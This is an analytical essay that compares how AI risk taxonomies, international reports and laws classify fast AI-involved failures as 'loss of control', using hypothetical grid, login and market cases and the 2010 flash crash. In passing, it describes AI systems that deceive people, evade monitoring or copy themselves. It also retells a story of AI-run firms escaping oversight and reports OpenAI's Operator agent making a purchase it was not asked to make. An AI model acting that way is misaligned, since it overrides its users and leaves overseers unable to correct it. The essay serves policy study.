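Diffusion of responsibility requires only that no unified group is accountable, so it can occur without a misaligned system. Critch and Russell point out that interactions between systems that are each "aligned" can harm society, and they give the 2010 flash crash as a real example. They also tell a story about a program that predicts people's behaviour from public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants cannot find work and steal to live, while the police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make its predictions more pessimistic. Like the forecaster in the grid case, the program has no goals.

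However, the story does not fit the first question very well. A group of scientists created the program, so a strict reader would answer yes and move on to what the scientists expected. Critch and Russell must be considering its users too, and their description of this type mentions the technology's "creation or use". If use counts, the grid case also moves closer to diffusion of responsibility.

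In their longer story, called the "production web", competing technology companies sell software that advises managers, and before long the software manages staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind and close. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight then trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster that way, until together they need nothing from outsiders. Each firm's software has learned, by imitating business leaders, to pursue some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Regulators and boards can no longer follow what the firms are doing. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

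It is debatable whether companies could use up the oxygen in this way without misalignment. Critch and Russell write that the companies turn out to have objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". If each company's software really served its shareholders, who need the oxygen to live, it is hard to see why it would help use it up. Competition is part of the answer, because a company that spends money on protecting the air loses business to one that doesn't, and the air gets hardly any cleaner. But shareholders who understood this would have years to demand a law binding every company, and faithful software could help them get it. The story is therefore more convincing if the software is at least somewhat misaligned. The market case is a clearer example of disaster without misalignment, since every program did what its owner wanted and nobody had time to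 pass a law.

The production web is also slow. People notice the change and worry about it long before the end. As in a fast disaster, they fail to stop it before the damage is past repair, but they fail because they cannot agree on when to slow down or shut the system off. An earlier alarm would do little to fix that. In the market case, by contrast, the risk desks had seven minutes and needed to see what the other firms were doing.

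Critch and Russell propose institutions that would monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, partly by requiring companies to report their use of computing and communications as they report their use of money. Such an institution might detect a harmful pattern that no single company could notice. Months before the crash, it might have found that dozens of programs had similar loss limits, in time for a regulator to impose a common halt.

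### Robust agent-agnostic processes

An earlier version of the production web appeared in Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the others keep going if one walker gets distracted, and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

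Critch tells several versions of the production web story, which differ in whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first, and in whether firms stop using banks or the banks automate themselves. All versions end the same way, because competition to produce more keeps pushing the economy in the same direction. Critch calls such a pressure a "control loop" and looks for one behind any robust process. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained in a comment as tkgilbert that the major decisions in such cases are easier to understand through roles, such as producer and consumer, than through particular agents.

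The crash in the market case fits this description well, because any large sale could have started it and a firm that held back would probably have sold a little later. In the grid case, only the tendering for forecasts would fit, and only if it rewarded a low average error.

Critch does not want people to treat such processes as agents, and he regards agent-based and process-based explanations as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But someone who focuses on agents would try to give each one better preferences, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce the competitive pressure or introduce more cooperative ways of interacting.

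In Critch's "flash war" story, two countries have systems that retaliate automatically, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, and one system malfunctions. In a second version, people receive the false alarm and retaliate themselves, as their governments have publicly instructed them to. The war can be called an accident because more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause, and Critch concludes that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" (robust agent-agnostic process) are not mutually exclusive labels.

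### Is one leaf enough?

Critch and Russell are formally right that their taxonomy covers every case, since each question has a yes and a no branch, and all three test cases reach a leaf. They admit that covering every case is worth little by itself, since one could also classify every disaster by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They also describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out. This type includes any harm without one accountable creator, which almost guarantees that the tree is exhaustive but puts a seven-minute crash and the slow takeover of an economy on the same leaf.

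The grid case could fall under three leaves even though the tree's set of branches is complete, because people can answer its questions consistently only if they already agree on what the technology is and what its creators expected. The questions also concern creators more than users. Suppose the software firm had warned the grid company in writing never to let a program act on its forecasts during storms, and the grid company had ignored the warning. A strict reader would still have to charge the firm with willful indifference, because it was aware of a substantial risk and intended no harm. The tree has no separate question about what the grid company expected.

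The other difficulty is joint causes. When a harm requires two failures together, engineers usually join them with an "and" in a fault tree, so that both remain visible. Critch and Russell's tree sends each harm down a single path. The login failure ends up under "worse than expected", which draws attention to the developer's careless labelling and away from the concentration of customers, for which no unified group was accountable. Under "bigger than expected", Critch and Russell discuss scope sensitivity, meaning that systems should behave more cautiously when more copies are running, which requires some communication between the copies. In their example, one bot can safely advise one person to have lunch in Central Park, but a million copies giving the same advice create a terrible crowd. Copies of the login classifier could have compared their rejection rates and stopped locking accounts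 when all the rates jumped at once. Someone who looked only at the leaf for the login failure would not find this remedy.

Critch and Russell seem to know that their types overlap. They observe that both of their stories about diffuse responsibility also show how copying can give a technology an unexpectedly large impact, and that indifferent creators make the unintended kinds of harm more likely. One could handle this overlap by going through the tree once for each contributor to a disaster. In the grid case, the forecasting firm might be classified under "worse than expected", the supplier of the dispatch program under "bigger than expected", and the way the parts came together under "diffusion of responsibility". This is less tidy, but it better serves their stated purpose of showing where to look for risks and what kinds of policy might work.

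### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A classifier can also account for several causes by recording different features of a risk separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland compile from existing risk classifications. This edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers assign each risk to one class for the entity that causes it, one for intent and one for timing.

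| Category | Class | Definition | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | 42% |
| Entity | Other | The risk comes from human–AI interaction, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
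| Intent | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| Intent | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| Timing | Other | The risk occurs in both phases or at no clearly specified time | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the risks in this way. The most common combination, at 18%, is intentional human action after deployment. Unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment, where many readers would put the grid case, accounts for 14%. These percentages describe risks people have written about, not actual incidents, and the researchers did not record how likely or severe each risk was.

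Slattery and colleagues classified each risk as its source presented it, so two true reports of the same blackout could be classified differently depending on their wording. The entity is AI if the source reports that the forecaster predicted the wind wrongly, but human if it reports that the firm trained the forecaster on too few storms, because their examples of human causes include choosing poor training data.

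The definitions of intent mention a goal without specifying whose. The forecaster has no goal, so its error cannot literally be an unexpected outcome of pursuing one. Slattery and colleagues seem to use "goal" more loosely, since they also classify biases that an AI system develops from incomplete training data as unintentional. The error would also count as unintentional if the goal were the firm's, which is to sell accurate forecasts. Timing is hard to classify in the shared-model case, because the labelling error came before the update's release and the harm came after it, while earlier versions of the classifier had already been in use. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now release, retrain and update models in continuous cycles.

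In the market case the harm was unintentional and came after deployment, but the entity that caused it is uncertain. AI systems made the decisions to sell, yet no single system's decision caused the crash. The paper's definition of "other" mentions interaction between humans and AI but not among AI systems. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has a looser definition, "Due to some other reason or ambiguous", which would include the crash. The crash fits better in the repository's second classification, by type of hazard, under "multi-agent risks", which include cascading failures. Only 7% of the source documents cover these risks. The grid and shared-model cases fit the hazard classification's heading for systems that lack capability or robustness.

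The repository takes some of its risks from *TASRA*. Slattery and colleagues adapted their scheme from a 2016 classification by Roman Yampolskiy, which Critch and Russell had criticised for assuming that the creators of a system share one intention. The published coding lists either a human or an AI as the entity for every classified risk from *TASRA*, and never "other", even where nobody in particular is responsible for the harm.

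Slattery and colleagues admit that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, and that they did not record how risks interact. A single reviewer classified each risk, and they have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same classes. This uncertainty also matters for events, because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, lists this scheme among its taxonomies. Two careful people who classified the blackout from different news stories could easily disagree about whether humans or AI caused it.

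### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by four kinds of cause. Malicious use is an intentional cause. An "AI race" is a structural cause, in which competition leads people to deploy unsafe systems although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidental and come from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. Rogue AIs are an internal cause, meaning the difficulty of controlling technology more intelligent than people. None of the three test cases involves malice or a rogue AI.

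The shared-model case is a clear example of organizational risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar mistake at OpenAI, where researchers were training a system to write helpful and uplifting text. While tidying the code, they reversed the sign of the reward, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. The system produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anybody stopped it. That error stayed inside a laboratory, but the login update went straight to thousands of services.

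The grid case resembles an example that Hendrycks and colleagues give, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of some valves, and the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was closed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in complex systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organisations should not rely on eliminating accidents and should also keep them from growing into catastrophes. In the grid case, a rule that kept some power stations in reserve would have kept the accident from growing into a catastrophe.

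Perrow's argument applies at least as well to forty interacting trading programs as to a reactor. For organisational risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remedies such as a strong safety culture, audits and several layers of defence. These are meant for one organisation at a time, so all forty firms could have adopted them and still crashed the market. An AI race might explain why the firms automated their trading, but not how their programs interacted.

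Hendrycks and colleagues combine these two sources when they discuss military competition, where they fear automated warfare in which accidents "spiral out of control before humans have the chance to intervene". Competition puts the weapons in place, and an accident then triggers them. They also use Chernobyl to show that catastrophes can occur without competition, since a state ran the reactor and the night shift that mishandled the safety test was under no pressure from a rival. A login developer could likewise have mislabelled its data even if it had no competitors.

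## Do international reports and laws count them as loss of control?

Governments and their advisers now use "loss of control" as a technical term, usually for an AI system that escapes human control and stays outside it. The three test cases differ because people could soon switch the machines off or take over from them, though too late to prevent the harm. In everyday language, the cases still match quite well the accidents Hendrycks and colleagues feared, which get out of control before anyone can intervene.

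### Where the International AI Safety Report puts them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the document with the broadest international backing. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. The first is malicious use, which includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. The second is malfunctions, which include reliability challenges and loss of control. The third is systemic risks, where the report discusses effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

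Strictly speaking, none of the three test cases falls within the report's scope, because the wind forecaster, the login classifier and the trading programs are all "narrow" systems. In the report's terms, that means they perform only one task or a few very similar ones. But the boundary isn't sharp. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to many tasks. If the forecasting firm had adapted a general-purpose model to predict the wind, the same blackout would have been within scope, so the categories are still worth applying to the three cases.

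The grid case belongs with the reliability challenges, which include failures on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model may misclassify images because the background lighting has changed, and a weather front unlike any in the training data causes a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI agents built on the same base model may fail together, which is close to the shared-model case, but they found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

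The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered the shared-model case more clearly than the 2026 edition does. Its section on single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure disrupts a whole system, warned that a flaw in one widely used model could make several industries fail at once. The report treated this as a systemic risk. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no such section, so its closest category for the login failure is a type of malfunction.

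The market case fits less well. Bengio and colleagues list conflicts between agents among the reliability challenges, and their example is a group of agents that mismanage a shared resource because each one's incentives work against the common good. Forty programs selling at once are a similar problem. But Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system failing to operate as its developer or user intended, and every trading program operated as intended. The crash therefore doesn't meet their definition of a malfunction, although it resembles an item on their list of malfunctions. It fits their definition of systemic risk better, because that covers risks that arise when AI changes how people behave and how organisations work.

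### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in two slightly different ways. In the summary and glossary, they define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the section on loss of control, they describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

That section also gives three conditions for such a scenario. First, an AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. Second, it must tend to use them harmfully. Third, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so.

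The forecaster and the login classifier cannot deceive anyone and have no tendency to, so they fail the first two conditions. All three cases come much closer to meeting the third. Bengio and colleagues assess a deployment by how critical its surroundings are (their examples are energy grids, financial systems and digital infrastructure), what the system has access to and what it has permission to do. The dispatch program ran on an energy grid and could switch off power stations without anyone's approval.

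The conditions are narrow because the section covers only *active* loss of control, in which an AI system itself undermines human control. Shah and colleagues place this under misalignment. A footnote in the section distinguishes it from *passive* loss of control. The distinction comes from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which explained it in the main text. Loss of control is passive in the 2025 sense if people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or if they stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to check. The 2025 edition connected this with automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated recommendations without enough scrutiny. It also pointed out that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

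This describes the grid and market cases well. The engineers had left the dispatch of power stations to a program that acted on each forecast before they could check it. The trading firms had delegated their selling to programs that sent orders faster than any risk desk could review them. The shared-model case fits the part about trust, since thousands of services installed the developer's update without looking at it.

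Bengio and colleagues keep the distinction, but only in the footnote and a glossary entry. Under their new definition, passive loss of control happens when a society adopts AI widely and relies on it too much for decisions or other important tasks. The definition no longer mentions speed, and it fits a population that gradually stops making its own decisions better than it fits a seven-minute crash. The footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy, which is about systemic risks. The 2025 edition said that passive loss of control had received particularly little study, and the next year's edition gave it less space than the 2025 edition had.

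The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement that AI systems could not yet cause an active loss of control applies to the models of 2025. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) expressed more concern, calling control-undermining behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The judgement may change as models become more capable, but it will still hold for a system that isn't goal-directed, such as a wind forecaster.

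### Getting control back after the harm is done

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. By this definition, the engineers in the grid case arguably never lost control, because they could have taken over by hand at any time. But they didn't know they needed to until the alarms sounded, and then they had only five minutes to find out why. It seems odd to call this control, just as it would be odd to say that a sleeping night watchman has a fire under control because he could put it out if he were awake.

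The first wording of the definition applies for those five minutes, because the engineers were looking for a broken power station and had no clear path to regaining control while they didn't know what had gone wrong. The second wording never applies, because they could still have saved most of the region by cutting off part of it, so regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues surely did not have five minutes of confusion in mind, but their first wording depends on what people can see at the time, which is very little in a fast disaster.

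In the market case, each firm could switch off its own program, so no single program was outside its owner's control. But nobody could stop all forty in time, so together they were outside anyone's control for seven minutes. Either way, the firms needed only to switch their programs off to regain control. In the shared-model case, the developer could have withdrawn the update at any time, and did so a few minutes after the first hour.

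So it is possible to lose control briefly, to lose it permanently, and to suffer harm that nobody can undo, in different combinations.

| Case | Brief loss of control | Permanent loss of control | Harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Arguably, for up to eleven minutes | No, because the engineers can run the power stations by hand | Yes, because people die during three days of frost |
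| Market | For seven minutes, if we consider the programs together | No, because each firm can switch its program off | Possibly, if households or firms are ruined while wages go unpaid |
| Shared model | Arguably, for about an hour | No, because the developer withdraws the update | Possibly, if some patients get treatment too late |

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that loss of control and catastrophe can occur separately. It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without making the internet collapse. It also says that general-purpose AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, and refers readers to its section on single points of failure for some examples. On that view, the shared-model case could be catastrophic without being a loss of control.

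It is also unclear when control was lost, even in a disaster that takes eleven minutes. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to identify when it happened. In the grid case, control may have been lost when the engineers misunderstood the alarms, or six minutes earlier, when the dispatch program shut down four stations that each needed half an hour to restart. It may also have been lost years earlier, when the company connected the forecasts directly to the power stations and left three people to supervise.

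If control was lost years earlier, the blackout was a consequence of that passive loss of control. This reading suits the market case best. After the crash, the firms could switch off their programs in a minute, but reversing the delegation that had made the crash possible would be much harder, because a single firm that went back to human traders might lose business to the other thirty-nine.

These differences also matter to the people who have to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording "extremely costly or impossible" to limit the term "loss of control" to scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk, which it says need a different and more urgent response. A response plan for such scenarios would presumably begin with containing the AI. In the test cases, containing the AI takes almost no effort, and most of the work is restarting power stations,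 paying wages and unlocking accounts.

Bengio and colleagues discuss this kind of work under societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. One of their examples shows how recovery can be slow when services depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

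### The European code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly, as covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the code lists possible origins of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. But it states only that the risks "may" come from these, so a model does not have to resist or evade anyone. The loss also does not have to be permanent.

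Read literally, the definition includes some very small events. Stix and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible. This could be called a loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent.

Stix and colleagues think the code should not be read so broadly. First, none of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature was nearly so minor. Second, the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and under the code such risks have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The second reason is stronger, because researchers who write about loss of control naturally choose dramatic scenarios, and their choices are weak evidence of what the drafters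 of a legal text meant.

The shared-model case would be large enough, since the failure reached thousands of services within an hour, but it is less clear that anyone lost the relevant ability. If losing one of the three abilities is enough, the developer arguably lost the first, because it wanted a model that turned away few genuine users and got one that turned away nearly all of them. But saying that a patient has "lost the ability to walk or talk" usually means that the patient can do neither. If we read the code the same way, the developer kept control, because it could still withdraw the update. The code doesn't apply to this case anyway, since it covers general-purpose models and a login classifier is not one.

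The code asks the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies that sign it also commit to tracking and documenting serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. This commitment covers serious incidents in general, so a company could not avoid it just by arguing that nobody had lost control. The code would place no duty on the companies in the test cases, although other EU rules for particular high-risk uses might still apply to the blackout.

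### American definitions

California's Senate Bill 53 makes loss of control a reportable incident, so a developer has to decide whether control was lost to know whether it has something to report under that heading. As Stix and colleagues describe the law, this duty falls on developers of the most advanced models. The firms behind the wind forecaster, the dispatch program and the login classifier would therefore not have to report anything under it, no matter how many people their products harmed.

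The broadest definition of loss of control that Stix and colleagues quote is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The definition refers to "an artificial intelligence system", which could be a narrow one, and lists seven ways a system can be out of control. One is subverting oversight or shutdown, but another is behaving contrary to the instructions or programming of its designers or operators. The last is that the system "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

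The login classifier may meet this definition, because its developer wanted it to admit genuine users and it rejected them. The forecaster is a more doubtful case, since it did roughly what it was trained to do, and a regional blackout does not obviously harm "humanity". The trading programs did what they were programmed to do. Their combined effect was unpredictable, but the bill's wording concerns the behaviour of a single system, so even this definition does not clearly cover the market case.

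A definition broad enough to include a faulty classifier risks including many ordinary software failures. Stix and colleagues worry that calling such events loss of control would make people sceptical of the larger danger. A broad definition would not lead to a flood of reports under the bill, because the Department of Energy would evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are rather than collect reports of past events.

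### Documents that create no duty to report

The OECD's definitions depend only on the harm and AI's part in it, not on whether anyone lost control. They cover narrow models and do not require a system to resist anyone, so all three test cases could qualify. They do not oblige anyone to report, but a government could base a reporting rule on them. Such a rule would suit fast disasters better than one that depends on loss of control, because a grid company knows within hours that a region has lost power, but it may take months to establish who could have stopped the dispatch program and when.

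The Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, imposes no duties either. Casper and Mindermann present it as an agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document". Its 2025 edition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, defined loss of control much as the *International AI Safety Report* does, but specified "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The 2026 edition describes attempts by AI to undermine control as early warnings of loss of control. One of its priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The forecaster and the classifier would give no such early warning, because they would behave the same way whether or not they were being tested.

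A companion report on AI agents is more useful for the test cases. Its ten principles include interruptibility, human oversight and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the permissions it needs. Least privilege could have kept some power stations in reserve in the grid case. Another principle, multi-agent stability, is the most relevant to the market case. But Casper and Mindermann report that work on systems of many agents is less mature than work on some of the other principles, so there are few established precautions for the market case, which is also the hardest to classify.

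### Apollo Research's graded account

The difficulty with all these definitions is that they usually require a yes or no answer. Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that at least one of four official definitions could reasonably cover. Twelve of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then distinguished three grades:

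- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

The research proposal does not count a deviation as a real loss of control. Eight of the twelve concrete scenarios were classed as bounded loss of control, and the other four, all about extinction, as strict. Under the proposal, an AI system can cause a loss of control without resisting people, because the trigger can be a malfunction unrelated to misalignment. However, the proposal is mainly about future, highly advanced systems, so it does not clearly include narrow models. As a research proposal, it also creates no duty to report.

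The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is a cost of about 1.4 billion dollars. The US government had used a threshold of one billion dollars in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation. They place each scenario on a scale that runs from 0, for a cost of one dollar, to 100, for a cost of 550 trillion dollars:

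Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control lies at about 62 on this scale. Suppose each day without electricity costs 50 dollars per person, leaving aside the deaths. In a region of ten million people, the three-day blackout in the grid case would cost 1.5 billion dollars and score just over 62, making it a bounded loss of control. In a region of one million, it would cost 150 million dollars and score about 55, making it a deviation. The forecaster, the dispatch program and the engineers could have done the same things in both regions. Stix and colleagues do not intend their boundaries to be exact. Cost is a sensible way to decide which events deserve a government's attention, but it does not measure how much control anyone had.

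The second problem with using cost is more serious for fast disasters. Stix and colleagues want to measure persistence as well as severity. By persistence they mean how hard the harm is to interrupt, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, not standing the fallen ones up again. The market crash could count as very persistent, because nobody could stop it while it lasted, or as barely persistent, because it ended in seven minutes.

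Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show this difference because they used the same cost estimate for persistence and severity, so every scenario has the same score on both axes. They argue that events which take longer to interrupt tend to cost more, and cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. This is a reasonable assumption for events of the same kind. But on their graph, a crash that ruins two banks in seven minutes has the same position as a failure that does equal damage over a year, although people would have had time to stop the slower one. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent and that cost may not be a perfect measure.

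### An older meaning of the term

Engineers used the term "loss of control" long before people worried about AI escaping human control. Stix and colleagues reviewed other industries and found that in aviation the term can refer to an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path. For cars, it can refer to a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended course, and in nuclear engineering to a chain reaction that leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl. A driver can lose control on ice without the car resisting, and may regain it within a second or hit a tree first.

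The grid case is a loss of control in this older sense, and the other two probably are as well. Stix and colleagues decided against adopting this sense because the term's meaning varies so much between and within industries, and because other industries have not yet had to deal with a machine that might itself drive the loss of control. The possibility of such a machine is a good reason to have a separate term for AI systems that undermine human control, but "active loss of control" already serves that purpose. If official documents used that term for such cases, they could describe the grid engineers as having lost control without suggesting that the dispatch program took it from them.

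## How were real fast failures classified, and who paid?

After a real disaster, people argue about the facts as well as the label, and fines or prison sentences may depend on the outcome. The 2010 flash crash resembles the market case. A 2012 trading error at the brokerage firm Knight Capital partly resembles the shared-model case, because a faulty software update set it off. Both events were over within an hour, and no program in either was working towards the harm.

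### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that day amid bad news about the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The steepest fall began at 2:41. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and soon rose. The circuit breakers that can halt the whole market never tripped, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints an edited summary of the official report.

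Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Trading firms' programs had paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. Sell orders then met placeholder bids as low as one cent, which firms post only because they have to quote some price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from 39.98 dollars to one cent in three minutes and were back at 39.51 a minute later, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Procter & Gamble fell by about 36%, according to testimony by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Yet the Dow Jones index, which includes Procter & Gamble, closed only 3.2% down.

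Investors who held their shares soon recovered most of the roughly one trillion dollars that had disappeared. People who sold at the wrong moment lost money. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Someone who had sold a 40-dollar share for one cent therefore got it back, but someone who had sold it for 20 dollars did not, because the price had fallen only 50%. Such prices were rare, since over 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes were sold within 10% of their earlier value.

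### A large sale in a nervous market

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gives the official explanation. The fund company's program tried to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second span, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. When trading volume rose, the fund company's program sold faster.

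The crash meets the counterfactual test for an accident, because the company could have cut the risk greatly by selling as it had before. Within the previous year it had made a sale at least as large, using human traders along with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number took twenty minutes. But the program did not malfunction, since it sold at the rate its user had chosen.

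But the report also describes a shortage of buyers before the large sale began. By 2:30, the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the early morning. People who summarised the report disagreed about which part mattered most. MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline. Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010) emphasised one firm's unusually large order, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* partly blamed the bad day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

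The report imposed no penalties and did not name the fund company. Staff at the two agencies declined to comment on whether they were investigating it, though one CFTC employee called the timing of the sale "unfortunate". The company, Waddell & Reed, had already said that it did not intentionally disrupt the markets.

### The man who faked his orders

In 2015 US authorities added a second explanation, which fits the category of misuse. Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had been "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. Many sell orders make other traders expect a fall, so the price drops and the spoofer can buy cheaply.

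Sarao had a program that kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the best price on offer and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May he ran it continuously for more than two hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). During that time, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest fall began, but kept placing other fake orders by hand until 2:45.

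When Sarao settled with the CFTC in November 2016, he admitted contributing to "an extreme order book imbalance", a large excess of sell orders over buy orders. The CFTC's order links this imbalance to the crash by citing the regulators' preliminary findings that a similar imbalance helped drive buyers away. According to the order, Sarao intended to move prices far enough to make a profit. It does not allege that he wanted a crash, so even the one person in this account who wanted prices to fall was not aiming for a collapse.

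He had to hand over $12.9 million, the total profit that the order attributes to his spoofing over several years, and pay a penalty of twice that amount, $25.7 million. Neither sum measures anyone's losses from the flash crash. The order directed the money to the CFTC, left anyone else free to sue him, and permanently banned him from trading on the regulated futures markets.

The two authorities also presented the case differently. The headline of the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) mentions "Flash Crash Day", while the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, a summary of the criminal case, describes years of spoofing and never mentions the crash. Prosecutors first charged Sarao with 22 counts that carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, and he pleaded guilty to two. In January 2020 a judge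 sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail, and the government asked for leniency because he had helped it identify other market cheats.

Whether Sarao caused the crash could have greatly affected his sentence, because US sentencing guidelines consider "reasonably foreseeable pecuniary harm", as World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* pointed out. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They also argued that even if it would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They analysed every order for E-minis, including orders that never led to a trade, and found almost no relationship between fake-looking orders far from the current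 price and later price movements.

The court order's figures support the same conclusion. While Sarao's main program was running, prices fell on average by more than one "tick", the smallest possible price change, which was about 0.025% of the price. In the crash, they fell by roughly two hundred ticks. However, the effect on a single day can be much larger than the average, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such an effect, since some firms' programs may have been looking for imbalances of this kind. Sarao's admission doesn't settle the matter, because he made it in a settlement and no trial tested it.

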